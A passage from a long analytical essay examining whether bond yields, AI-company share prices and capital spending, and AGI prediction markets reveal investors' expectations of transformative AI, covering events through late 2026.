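The timing is harder to explain. In the 2026 version, yields start to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release and change little afterwards. That seems too early for most leaks, although some people do learn about models in advance. Björkegren points to a prediction market on GPT-5's release date, where the odds began to move only four days before the launch. Information about a model's abilities can spread earlier than news of its release date, and rumors about GPT-5 had circulated for months. Still, if bond investors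 were reacting to the models, yields should make at least some of their move when everyone can use them.

The size of the movements raises a similar doubt. If releases carry important news, yields should move more than usual around them, sometimes up and sometimes down. In the 2025 version, Andrews and Farboodi instead found that yields moved by about the usual amount (for ten-year Treasury bonds over 15 days, the p-value was 0.34) but fell unusually often. They wrote that they had not expected this.

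Such a one-sided pattern is also hard to reconcile with an efficient market, since traders could profit by buying long-term bonds whenever a release seemed near. A run of surprises in the same direction could produce this pattern for a few years, since AI did repeatedly improve faster than many people expected. Release dates could also have coincided by chance with rises and falls in interest rates. Releases after July 2026 would be a cleaner test, because Andrews and Farboodi had by then published their choice of companies, windows and methods.

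## Why long-term real yields had risen by 2026

Yields tended to fall around the release of new AI models, but they rose steeply over the whole period. On 2 December 2026, ten-year TIPS yielded 2.91% and 30-year TIPS 3.28%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Selected Interest Rates* (2026). Five years earlier, both yields were below zero. The 2023 argument took low real rates as evidence that investors did not expect transformative AI soon. The rise since then could mean that they have begun to expect it, but it could also have little to do with AI.

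### The path of yields since 2021

The first four rows below are monthly averages from two series in FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database: *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* (2025) and *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). The last column is a rough forward rate for the two decades starting ten years later, calculated from the 10-year and 30-year yields.

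| Date | 10-year TIPS | 30-year TIPS | Forward rate, years 10 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | −1.06% | −0.44% | −0.1% |
| November 2022 | 1.52% | 1.60% | 1.6% |
| October 2023 | 2.41% | 2.48% | 2.5% |
| December 2024 | 2.09% | 2.31% | 2.4% |
| 2 December 2026 | 2.91% | 3.28% | 3.5% |

About two thirds of the rise in the ten-year yield, and more than half of the rise in the 30-year yield, came before December 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on the last day of November, and Christensen and Rudebusch show that few Americans were searching Google for "artificial intelligence" until then. The Federal Reserve's fight against inflation explains this part of the rise better than AI does. The Fed raised its overnight rate from near zero in March 2022 to nearly 4% by November. Yields also started unusually low. The 30-year real yield had averaged about 1.1% in the 2010s.

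The second large rise came in 2026. The ten-year real yield fell to its low for the year, 1.72%, on 27 February (Convextrade, *10Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026*), about when the war in Iran began. In September, Chinn (2026) noted in *Is It Real?* that most of the increase in ordinary ten-year yields since that day had come from real yields. The Treasury sold a new 30-year TIPS at a real yield of 2.473% in February and sold more of the same bond at 2.973% in August. The August yield was the highest at any 30-year TIPS auction since October 2001, according to Enna (2026) in *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*. Yields dipped in October and then recovered.

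Real borrowing costs rose internationally, as Robertson reported. Christensen and Rudebusch also cite studies that found a higher natural rate in the euro area and Canada. An explanation that applies only to the United States is therefore probably incomplete.

### How AI could raise yields

Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr described two possible effects of AI in a February 2026 speech that Christensen and Rudebusch quote. People may save less now if they expect AI to raise their wages, and companies will want a lot of capital to take advantage of the technology. Lower saving and higher investment both push real interest rates up.

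These effects come from different beliefs. People who save less because they expect to be richer are acting on the belief that the interest-rate rule describes, which is that consumption will be much higher later. A company that borrows to build a data center only needs to believe that it will earn more than the interest. The company might expect to take customers from a competitor, which would leave total consumption unchanged.

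AI companies can also raise Treasury yields by selling their own bonds. If they sell large amounts of long-term bonds, investors have to bear more of the risk that yields will rise, and will ask for a higher term premium on government bonds too. This can happen whatever the buyers believe about economic growth. A life insurer could think data centers are a waste of money and still buy the bonds, provided it expects the companies to repay.

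Economists use models to divide a yield into the term premium and the average short-term rate that investors expect. Vizer, a pseudonymous data blogger, applied the New York Fed's estimates to the year ending in late November 2026 in *10-Year Treasury Yield History* (2026). The ordinary ten-year yield rose 0.90 points, of which about 0.36 came from the term premium and 0.54 from expected short-term rates. According to EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026), the housing economist Tom Lawler compared three models for 2026 and also found that expected short-term rates explained much of the rise, but the models gave different results for the term premium. By the New York Fed's estimates, AI companies' bonds could therefore have added at most 0.36 points through the term premium, and only if government debt added nothing.

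Research on government borrowing gives a rough idea of how much AI borrowing could raise long-term real yields. Christopher Gust and Arsenios Skaperdas surveyed this research in a 2024 Federal Reserve working paper and found that a lasting rise in the deficit of 1% of economic output raises those yields by one to six basis points. An older study by Thomas Laubach put the effect of a projected rise in the deficit at about 25 basis points.

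If AI companies borrowed an extra 1% of US output every year (a little over $300 billion), and their bonds affected Treasury yields as much as government bonds do, real yields would be 0.01 to 0.25 percentage points higher. Three times as much borrowing would raise them by 0.03 to 0.75 points.

The assumption that the two kinds of bond are interchangeable probably makes these figures too high, since many buyers of Treasury bonds want something safer than corporate bonds. On the other hand, borrowing is only part of the demand for capital, because a company that builds data centers out of its profits uses money that its shareholders could have lent to someone else. Most of the studies in the survey use data from before 2010, when no industry was investing on this scale.

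### War, inflation and the Federal Reserve

Enna, a financial journalist who writes about TIPS, attributes the 2026 rise mostly to inflation caused by the war in Iran, along with growing government and corporate borrowing. Inflation is not an obvious reason for TIPS yields to rise, because TIPS already compensate their owners for it. If investors had only expected prices to rise faster, yields on ordinary Treasury bonds would have gone up and TIPS yields would have stayed the same.

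Long-term real yields had probably risen because investors expected the Federal Reserve to fight inflation. Consumer prices rose by 3.72% in the year to September 2026, but the inflation rate that investors expected over the next ten years fell from 2.26% to 2.11% between December 2025 and December 2026, by Vizer's figures. Investors evidently thought inflation would come down, and central banks usually bring it down by keeping short-term rates high for a while. The Federal Reserve did raise its overnight rate in September.

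News from the Middle East sometimes moved real yields within hours. On the morning of 23 July, a ten-year TIPS traded at a real yield of 2.38%. The yield rose to 2.41% as tensions grew, and the Treasury's auction later that day ended at 2.438%, the highest for that maturity since October 2008 (Enna, 2026, *10-year TIPS auction gets real yield of 2.438%*). Some of that increase reflected weak demand at the auction.

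This explanation works better for ten-year bonds than for longer ones. In the year to December 2026, the ten-year real yield rose by about 1.05 points and the 30-year yield by about 0.7, so the forward rate for the final two decades of the 30 years rose by just over half a point. A fight against inflation in 2026 and 2027 can raise the average short-term rate over ten years, but it should make almost no difference to rates in the 2040s. A slower-moving cause, such as growing public debt or a higher natural rate, must explain the half point.

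The distant rates rose least over this year, the opposite of what should have happened if investors had come to expect explosive growth beginning in the late 2030s.

### Public debt

The US government's finances worsened a great deal during the same years. According to Christensen and Rudebusch, the Congressional Budget Office's projection of federal debt ten years ahead rose by about 20% of economic output in the first half of the decade. More debt can raise the natural rate, because the government competes with companies for savings, and the term premium, because investors have to hold more long bonds.

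An episode in August 2026 suggests that the supply of long-term bonds affects their yields. On August 19, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the government would double its purchases of its own long-term bonds and borrow more through short-term bills. The announcement contained no news about AI or economic growth. Enna wrote that yields on 30-year bonds, both ordinary and inflation-protected, briefly fell by about nine basis points, although the extra purchases came to only about $2 billion a week. Yields rose back a little the next morning. They may have fallen partly because investors guessed that the Treasury would do more if yields kept rising.

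Economists at the Federal Reserve reached a similar conclusion by studying the Georgia Senate elections of January 2021, which gave the Democrats control of the Senate and led investors to expect more government borrowing. According to Christensen and Rudebusch, these economists found that a larger supply of debt affects the term premium more than the natural rate.

### Adding up the days with news

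To find out which kinds of news had raised the natural rate, Christensen and Rudebusch adapted a method that the economist Sebastian Hillenbrand had used to study the Federal Reserve. They first estimated the natural rate daily using four models. The models use TIPS prices to estimate the average short-term real rate investors expect from five to ten years ahead, after removing the term premium. Two of the models also use ordinary Treasury yields, and some correct for how hard TIPS are to sell.

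They then listed 52 dates with federal budget news and 26 dates on which leading companies released AI models, and took a three-day window centered on each date. Adding up the yield changes within these windows shows how much of the total rise happened around each kind of news.

The table gives the changes from each estimate's lowest point, in 2020 or 2021, to 30 September 2025.

| Days counted | Average change in the natural rate | Range across the four models |
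|---|---|---|
| All days | +116 basis points | +96 to +147 |
| Around budget news | +23 | +17 to +34 |
| Around AI releases | −28 | −35 to −23 |
| Around Federal Reserve meetings | −23 | −39 to −6 |

Budget news accounts for about a fifth of the rise, while AI releases coincided with a fall. Christensen and Rudebusch also included the Federal Reserve's meetings because Hillenbrand had found that most of the decline in long-term yields between 1989 and 2021 happened around them. Investors might wait until these meetings to judge what other news means for interest rates. If they still did so after 2020, the effect of AI or public debt could have appeared around the meetings instead of when the news came out. But the natural rate also fell around the meetings.

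The budget estimate probably understates the effect of debt on yields, because the natural rate excludes the term premium, where debt seems to matter most. In the same windows, the real yield for a five-year period starting five years ahead rose by about 70 basis points in total, roughly a third of its rise since January 2020. This estimate is too imprecise to exclude zero.

For AI, the study's averages imply that ten-year TIPS yields fell by almost a percentage point over the 75 days inside the windows. A fall in the natural rate makes up about a quarter to a third of that decline. The statistical significance of the natural-rate fall is borderline, with three of the four estimates significant at the 10% level and only one at the 5% level.

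A larger weakness of the method is that it can miss news that arrives slowly. Suppose investors become a little more optimistic about AI every week as they hear from companies that use it, but each new model turns out slightly worse than they had hoped. The natural rate would rise between releases and fall around them, so the windows would show a decline even though AI had caused the whole increase. Christensen and Rudebusch acknowledge that investors may learn about AI through earnings calls, rumors and gradual adoption.

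The estimates have two other limits as evidence about AI timelines. Their data end in September 2025, before the 2026 rise, and they cover short-term rates only for the period five to ten years ahead. Investors who expected transformative AI in 20 years could therefore demand higher yields on 30-year bonds without changing the natural rate that these models estimate.

Still, the results don't support the idea that AI raised the natural rate, and Christensen and Rudebusch consider the rise a puzzle. They suggest looking at global causes. For example, Asian exporters and oil producers may be putting less of their savings into Western assets, and investors may demand more compensation for inflation risk after the post-pandemic surge in inflation. Investment in low-carbon energy could also raise demand for capital. The study doesn't test any of these explanations.

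### The dispute among central bankers

Officials at the Federal Reserve disagree about whether AI raises the natural rate. Barr thinks it does, and in his February speech he said he had "modestly" raised his estimate of the natural rate in 2025 because of higher productivity. Kevin Warsh, who now chairs the Federal Reserve, and Stephen Miran, a former governor, think rates should be lower because of AI. Warsh has called AI "structurally disinflationary". As Christensen and Rudebusch describe this view, AI keeps lowering costs and expanding what the economy can produce, so the central bank can hold real rates lower for some time without causing inflation.

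Much of the disagreement is about timing. If companies can produce more before anyone spends more, that puts downward pressure on prices, and Warsh is right for as long as it lasts. If households spend in anticipation of higher wages, and companies build data centers that will take years to pay off, demand grows first. The central bank then needs higher real rates to keep inflation down, as Barr expects. The interest-rate rule supports Barr's view in the long run, because it ties the real rate to growth whatever happens to prices.

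The evidence so far does not show whether Warsh or Barr is right. Expected inflation fell slightly over the past year, which fits Warsh's view, but real yields rose by about a percentage point, which fits Barr's. Tight monetary policy would produce both changes on its own. Christensen and Rudebusch examined what might have lowered the natural rate around AI releases, but found nothing in saving rates or forecasters' inflation expectations that confirmed Warsh's explanation or the alternatives.

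Neither side is describing explosive growth. Both are discussing modest changes in estimates of the natural rate, while people with the shortest AI timelines would have to predict changes of several percentage points, or tens of points. The same officials also disagree about how government borrowing affects the natural rate. Governor Christopher Waller warned in 2024 that large deficits would push it up, whereas Miran argued in 2025 that fiscal policy, including higher tariffs, was pushing it down.

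### How much extra growth the rise could represent

Halperin thinks rates are still far too low, even after the rise. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reported Halperin's rule of thumb that every extra percentage point of growth should add about one point to real rates. If the economy were going to grow by 5% or 10% a year, as some heads of AI companies have suggested, he expected the effect on interest rates to "swamp everything else". With impatience at 1% a year, the rule implies a real rate of 6% for 5% growth and 11% for 10% growth, while the 30-year rate is a little over 3%.

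If AI explained the whole rise, the same rule of thumb would give the most extra growth the rise could represent. That maximum depends heavily on the starting date. The last column adds the larger of the two increases to ordinary growth of 2%.

| Rise measured from | 10-year real yield | 30-year real yield | Implied growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 4.0 points | 3.7 points | 6.0% |
| November 2022 | 1.4 points | 1.7 points | 3.7% |
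| December 2025 | 1.05 points | 0.7 points | 3.1% |

November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, is a more sensible starting point than 2021 for estimating AI's effect on long-term real yields. The rise since then leaves room for at most 1.7 percentage points of extra growth, which would still nearly double the economy's usual growth rate for 30 years. The rise since 2021 is large enough for growth of 6%, but only if AI caused the increase in 2022, when the Federal Reserve was raising rates quickly and ChatGPT had not yet been released.

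These limits are not strict. In the cross-country data that Chow and colleagues collected, real rates rose by only about half a point for each point of expected growth. At that rate, the rise since November 2022 could reflect about 3.2 extra points of expected growth, enough to bring the total to just over 5%, but not to 10%. Other forces, such as an aging population or fear of losing work to AI, may also have lowered yields. If they lowered real yields by a point over these years, AI could have added a point more than the table allows.

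At these higher yields, the 2023 argument is no longer much of an objection to a timeline like Ajeya Cotra's. Her timeline adds roughly three points to the 30-year rate. Subtracting them from the current yield leaves a rate without AI of about 0.3%, close to the actual yield in early 2020. In late 2022, the same subtraction left −1.5%. The rise in yields is not evidence for her timeline either, because many other things could have caused it. A 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years would still require a rate without AI of about −3.2%, and a 50% chance within five years would require about −9.7%.

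## What share prices and AI investment imply

Share prices and company spending suggest much higher hopes for AI than bond yields do. In early October 2026, Nvidia was close to becoming the first company worth $6 trillion (Bloomberg, *Nvidia on Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value*, 2026). Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, which buy Nvidia's chips for their cloud businesses, made more than $210 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). The four companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in all of 2026.

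About three quarters of the largest cloud companies' capital spending goes to AI, according to *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026). Some of this spending depends on a few AI developers. Amazon, for example, is building partly for OpenAI, which has committed to use two gigawatts of its Trainium chips, and Anthropic, which has committed to use five.

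People who expect transformative AI can reasonably cite this spending as evidence, because a company that builds data centers nobody wants to use loses the money it spent, while someone who only makes a forecast risks little. Wachter and Wachter found that the same four companies and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022 and planned to invest about $755 billion in 2026, or 2.4% of US economic output. Investment in the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5%.

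Nvidia's high share price is weaker evidence about AI timelines than it seems. Bloomberg noted that the company's valuation was near multi-year lows even though its shares were at a record high, so profits, or analysts' forecasts of them, must have grown faster than the share price. Investors were mostly paying for chips that Nvidia was already selling or expected to sell soon, and they could value those sales without predicting AI progress into the 2040s.

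### Faster growth can lower share prices

A share is worth the dividends it will pay, discounted to today. If dividends grow at a rate g forever and investors discount them at a rate r, the price is the dividend divided by r − g. Faster growth raises g, but under the interest-rate rule it also raises r by σ points for every point of growth. Substituting r = ρ + σg gives

price / dividend = 1 / (ρ + (σ − 1)g)

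The table uses impatience (ρ) of 2%.

| σ | Price-dividend ratio at 2% growth | At 5% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 14 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 62.5 | 100 |

If σ is 2, three extra points of growth raise the discount rate by six points, and share prices fall by 43% on the day investors hear the news. If σ is 1, the higher discount rate cancels the effect of faster growth, and prices do not move. Prices rise only if σ is below 1.

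Economists do not agree on which case is right. Chow and colleagues observe that macroeconomic models usually have σ above 1, while models of asset prices usually have it below 1. They also cite a study of mortgage borrowers that implies a σ of 10, in which case the ratio would drop from 5 to about 2. (One sentence in their 2023 paper states the relationship backwards, but the mortgage example has it right.)

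The formula assumes that everyone is certain of the growth rate, that growth lasts forever, and that dividends grow as fast as consumption. It also assumes that nobody expects extinction, since expecting it would lower share prices. The assumption of permanent growth is especially strong. With σ at 0.8, the price becomes infinite when growth reaches 10%, so the formula cannot describe explosive growth in that case.

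Uncertainty alone does not change the result for σ = 1. Wachter and Wachter's model includes random booms and disasters and sets consumption smoothing at 1. In this model, shares in the whole economy sell for 49.5 times their dividends in every scenario, with or without AI.

### Who receives the profits

Today's shareholders may not receive all of the growth. Suppose dividends on existing shares grow x percentage points more slowly than the economy. The ratio becomes

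price / dividend = 1 / (ρ + (σ − 1)g + x)

With σ at 0.8 and growth at 5%, losing two percentage points a year cuts the ratio from 100 to 33. Ordinary growth with no such loss gives a ratio of 62.5, so even people who expect the boom would pay less for shares than they would in that case.

Shareholders might lose out if several companies sell similar AI models, because competition would lower prices and give customers most of the benefit. New companies may also take the profits. An investor betting on cars in 1900 could not have bought Ford or General Motors, because neither existed. Chow and colleagues add that a government might nationalize a company that built transformative AI, and that some developers might promise to give away profits above a certain level. Higher taxes would also reduce shareholders' returns.

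Issuing new shares also makes a company's total value grow faster than its share price. If a company doubles in value but has issued 50% more shares to pay for data centers, each share gains only a third. The original owners have not necessarily lost anything, since the new investors' money paid for part of the growth, but profits per share grow more slowly than total profits.

For AI companies, x could instead be negative, because they may take revenue from other companies or replace workers. Their shares can then rise steeply even if the economy grows no faster.

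### AI shares as insurance

*Hedging the Singularity* estimates how much the fear of being displaced by AI might raise what investors pay for AI shares. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, specified the argument, and AI agents built the model and wrote most of the paper. He notes that one of its propositions is wrong as written, but that proposition is about whether households would want to block AI, not about share prices.

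In the model, a typical household can buy listed shares but not stakes in private AI companies. Each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden jump in AI productivity that raises total consumption by 50%. If one occurs, the household's share of the total halves, so its consumption falls by 25% (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75).

Listed AI companies pay 15% of all dividends before the singularity and 32% afterwards. Total dividends also grow by half, so AI companies' dividends rise 3.2-fold, while other companies' dividends rise by only a fifth. With risk aversion of 4, an extra dollar is worth 0.75^(−4), or about 3.2, times as much to the poorer household, so AI shares pay more when the household needs the money more.

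| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it causes extinction | Price-dividend ratio, AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

If there were no chance of a singularity, AI shares and other shares would both sell for about 9.5 times dividends. A 1% yearly chance, or roughly 10% over a decade, is enough to make AI shares twice as expensive as the others relative to dividends. An observer who took the high price as a sign that investors expected transformative AI soon would overestimate its likelihood and misjudge how investors felt about it.

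The premium depends on the household's loss. If the household kept its full share of consumption, it would be 50% richer after the singularity, and an extra dollar would be worth a fifth as much to it as before. By the paper's formula, a 1% yearly chance of the same boom would then lower the ratio for AI shares slightly, to about 9.1.

The model is better for showing that this motive could matter than for measuring it. The evidence for the model is that the technology-heavy NASDAQ index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but faster profit growth explains part of that, and the S&P 500 contains many of the same companies. The S&P 500's actual ratio was about 94 in May 2026, far above every ratio in the table. The model also fails for larger changes. If output rises tenfold while the household's share falls to a twentieth of its former size, AI shares become so valuable as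 insurance that the model gives them no finite price.

Data on who owns AI shares would provide a better test. If people buy these shares mainly as insurance, those whose jobs AI threatens should own more of them than people with similar wealth and safer jobs.

### What the spending implies about growth

Capital spending avoids some of these problems because it shows what companies build, whatever their shares cost. Wachter and Wachter use it to infer how productive companies think AI has become. In their model, the AI sector's output is

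Y = z^(1−α) × K^α

where K is capital, z is productivity and α is one third. Companies add capital until the last unit earns just enough to cover a 15% return and the 25% of its value that it loses each year. The amount of capital they want is then proportional to z, so a company that wants twice as much capital must think AI is twice as productive.

The next step is to estimate how much more capital the five companies want. If the $155 billion they invested in 2022 only replaced the quarter of their equipment that wore out, they owned $620 billion of equipment. Wachter and Wachter expect them to invest $2,452 billion between 2024 and 2027. After replacing what wears out, they would own about 2.7 times as much equipment as before, so productivity must have risen by the same factor to justify the spending.

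This estimate holds up reasonably well when its inputs change. No company has published a forecast for 2027, and the $1,090 billion assumed for that year is almost half the total. If spending in 2027 only matched 2026, the factor would be 2.4. Research Affiliates' *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* (2026) argues that more than half of 2026 spending replaces obsolete hardware. Faster depreciation lowers the value of the hardware the companies owned in 2022 as well as what they own later. With a yearly loss of 40%, the same formula gives a factor of 3.1.

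A 2.7-fold rise in the AI sector's productivity adds only about 5% to total output by 2030, because the sector started at about 3% of the economy. To get larger effects, Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030.

| Scenario | Probability | AI's share of output | Total extra output | Extra growth per year, 2024–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
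| Moderate (no further boom) | 25% | 8% | 5% | 0.8 points |
| Transformative (one more) | 50% | 19% | 20% | 2.8 points |
| Singularity (two more) | 25% | 39% | 58% | 8.3 points |

Only the moderate scenario follows from the spending. Wachter and Wachter chose a 50% chance of another boom because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty, and they cite the wide spread of AI forecasts in support. The investment data would look the same if the true chance were 5%.

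Even in the singularity scenario, growth is far below 30% a year. The scenario might still meet the looser definition of transformative AI, since output per person in Britain rose by about 70% over the 80 years of the first industrial revolution.

The paper uses share prices to estimate growth after 2030. The S&P 500 traded at 94 times dividends, a dividend yield of 1.06%. Wachter and Wachter add a 5% risk premium to the 30-year real yield of 2.7%, which gives a discount rate of about 8%. Dividends must then grow by about 7% a year to justify the price. In their model, that growth rate implies a 4% chance each year of another boom.

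This part of the argument is much weaker. A risk premium of 3% would reduce the implied growth to less than 5%. Companies also return money through share buybacks, and if these were as large as dividends, implied growth would fall by another point. The same calculation would have been badly wrong in early 2000, when the S&P 500 had a dividend yield of just over 1% and long-term TIPS yielded about 4%. It would have implied growth of roughly 8% a year forever, shortly before share prices fell by almost half.

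The calculation also conflicts with the paper's own model of interest rates. In that model, the price-dividend ratio is 49.5 however likely booms are, so we could not infer the likelihood of a boom from a ratio of 94. The 7% estimate works only if the discount rate stays fixed while expected growth rises, but under the paper's interest-rate rule, the discount rate rises with expected growth.

### Whose expectations the spending reflects

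Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* accepts the spending as a good measure of what AI firms believe, though it notes that the growth estimates depend on many assumptions. But five companies are a small sample of society, and their managers do not always need their shareholders' agreement. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, controls a majority of the votes at Meta.

US companies' investment in equipment would have been falling without AI spending, according to an analysis by Pantheon Macroeconomics (Edwards, 2026, *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative*). Apple has not increased its spending as its rivals have (*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, 2026). In a survey of 6,000 executives, about 90% of firms reported no productivity gain from AI over the previous three years (*The $650B Zero-ROI Disconnect*, 2026).

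Other companies may still expect a lot from AI. The survey covered the past, and a real boom could draw money into data centers and leave less for everything else. But showing that rapid growth is widely expected requires evidence other than the spending of five companies.

Even those five may not expect the economy to grow much faster. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) estimates that a fully used data center pays for itself in about a year. If so, a company with customers waiting would build more regardless of what it expected for 2035. The chips last only about four years, so spending on them is little evidence of what companies expect in the distant future, whereas a 30-year bond yield reflects expectations over decades.

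Companies may also build to protect themselves. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) points out that a cloud company that stops investing risks losing its customers to rivals. If each company hopes to win most of the market, together they will build more than the market needs.

Wachter and Wachter try to answer this last objection by repeating their calculation for each company separately, as if it expected to be the only survivor. The productivity gains needed to justify the spending range from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle. But a sole survivor would also inherit its rivals' customers, and the separate calculations count this expected gain in customers as a productivity gain. If five equal companies each expected to take the whole market, each would want five times as much equipment even if AI became no more productive.

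### What a $6 trillion valuation requires

To justify a value of $6 trillion at a real discount rate of 8% and long-term growth of 2.5%, Nvidia must pay its shareholders 5.5% of that value, or $330 billion, a year. If it keeps half its revenue as profit and pays all of it out, it needs revenue of about $660 billion a year. The four cloud companies together are spending roughly that much a year on AI, including buildings and power equipment.

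Nvidia's customers must then earn enough to keep buying. According to *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, their AI revenue has to cover

depreciation + running costs + r × K

where K is the capital invested and r is the return that investors require. If chips lose a quarter of their value each year, purchases of $660 billion a year support a stock of $2.64 trillion. At a 15% return, customers need $660 billion for depreciation and $396 billion for investors, or about $1.06 trillion a year. Buildings, electricity and staff might bring the total to $2 trillion, which is about 6% of US economic output.

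Nvidia's valuation seems to require a $2 trillion industry, but transformative AI would be far larger. Wachter and Wachter interpret Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year. Together they would add $52 trillion to annual output, 26 times that $2 trillion.

Investors could still be paying for a small chance of that future. If Nvidia had a 10% chance of being worth $60 trillion and a 90% chance of being worth nothing, its expected value would also be $6 trillion. But an extra $52 trillion would make the US economy about 2.7 times as large, and with σ at 1, each dollar would then be worth only about 38% as much to investors as it is now. The chance of the $60 trillion outcome would therefore have to be about 27% to support the same price. The share price alone doesn't show whether investors are pricing in that gamble or steady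 sales of $660 billion a year.

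## What prediction markets say about when advanced AI arrives

Several websites let people bet directly on when advanced AI will arrive, so we don't have to infer a forecast from bond or share prices. A prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens, and a price of 64 cents suggests a probability of roughly 64%. People trade with real money on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest of these markets. Manifold uses a play currency called mana, which users can give to charity but not withdraw, as AI Impacts explains. Metaculus users earn only a reputation for accuracy.

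Most of the questions concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI as capable as a person at most kinds of mental work. Forecasters expect it soon. As of October 2026, the median date on Metaculus for the first general AI system was November 2030, less than a third of the way through the life of a new 30-year bond. Bond yields seem to rule out transformative AI that soon, unless bettors and bondholders are predicting different things.

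### What each contract pays for

Kalshi's broadest contract pays if any company announces that it has achieved AGI. The crypto wallet Solflare offers the contract, and its page *When will any company achieve AGI?* gives the full rule. The company must state explicitly that it has "achieved, attained, reached, or developed" AGI. Phrases such as "near-AGI" do not count, and nobody has to test the system. A second Kalshi contract covers only OpenAI, and Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* lists OpenAI as the only source for the result.

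Polymarket's contract also depends on OpenAI. The 2025 version, reproduced in Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025*, required OpenAI or an official representative to announce that the company had created AGI. A "consensus of credible reporting" could help determine the outcome.

These prices are forecasts of what companies will say. *Forecasting AGI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that OpenAI might announce AGI to promote its technology, so the contract probably overstates the chance that AGI has arrived. A company could also build AGI without calling it that, for example to avoid regulation, which would make the price too low.

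The main Metaculus question is about the technology. Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, asked for the date when a single system meets four conditions:

- It passes a two-hour Turing test, in which judges who are trying to expose it exchange text, images and audio with it and with people.
- It controls a robot well enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions.
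- It answers at least 75% of questions correctly in every subject of a broad academic test, and 90% on average.
- It solves at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first try.

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies these rules. Manifold's best-known AGI market needs only a demanding Turing test.

| Platform | Event | Forecast | Date | Participation |
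|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi (real money) | Any company announces AGI | 64% before 2029, 71% before 2030, 73% before 2031 | By June 2026 | – |
| Kalshi (real money) | OpenAI announces AGI | 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028, 44% before 2030 | By April 2026 | – |
| Polymarket (real money) | OpenAI announces AGI | 12% before 2027 | 3 June 2026 | $78,000 traded |
| Manifold (play money) | AI passes a demanding Turing test | Expected year 2046 | By May 2026 | 1,100 traders, 1.1 million mana traded |
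| Metaculus (no money) | First "weakly general" AI | Median September 2027 | By October 2026 | 1,800 forecasters |
| Metaculus (no money) | First general AI | Median November 2030 | By October 2026 | 1,900 forecasters |

The Polymarket figures come from ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* and the Manifold figures from Manifold's *AGI When?*.

Small changes in a question's wording move the forecast date by years. In August 2025, the median on Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was March 2029. In October 2025, the median for the general AI question, which also requires robotics and the written tests, was October 2033.

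The definitions can also produce an odd sequence. Metaculus forecasters expected superintelligent AI about 28 months after the first weakly general system. Adding that to the median date for weakly general AI, September 2027, gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. A superintelligent system might arrive before anyone has asked it to build a toy car, which the definition of general AI requires. Medians do not strictly add up in this way, and far fewer people answered the question about superintelligence, but the sequence is a reason not to treat any of these dates as the moment when AI becomes powerful.

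### Jensen Huang's declaration

On 6 September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived. He was writing about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had trained on 100,000 Nvidia chips and released three days earlier. Roytburg counted two earlier declarations by Huang. In March, Huang had defined AGI as the ability to create a $1 billion company, but he did not mention that test in September. The AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to make the claim.

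Halperin denied that AGI had arrived, using a stricter standard under which AI must match the versatility of a well-educated adult. Marcus and the researcher Miles Brundage have turned that standard into ten tasks, which include writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay and mastering a new video game within hours. Halperin also said that GPT-5.6 had moved his playlists to Spotify but needed three hours of supervision. That is poor evidence about Astra, which is a newer model.

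On a strict reading, Huang's post could not settle Kalshi's contract, because the rule requires a company to say that it has itself achieved AGI, and Huang credited OpenAI's model. OpenAI came closer to meeting the rule. Its president, Greg Brockman, called Astra the beginning of the AGI era, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). But when reporters asked whether it could herald AGI, he answered, "I think it might be about this model." Had he left out "might", holders of "yes" contracts would have had a good case for payment, even though the model would have been the same.

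TMTPost's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* reported that other OpenAI executives considered the work 80% complete and expected to have an internal AGI system by the end of 2026. The Kalshi and Polymarket prices in the table all predate these statements, so they may be well out of date.

The stock market's response was just as hard to interpret. On the next trading day, Nvidia's shares fell 2%, while shares in CoreWeave, a cloud company that depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15%. The analyst Gil Luria thought investors were responding to OpenAI's return to the lead, which they could do without any opinion on whether Astra was AGI.

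### Disputes over who decides

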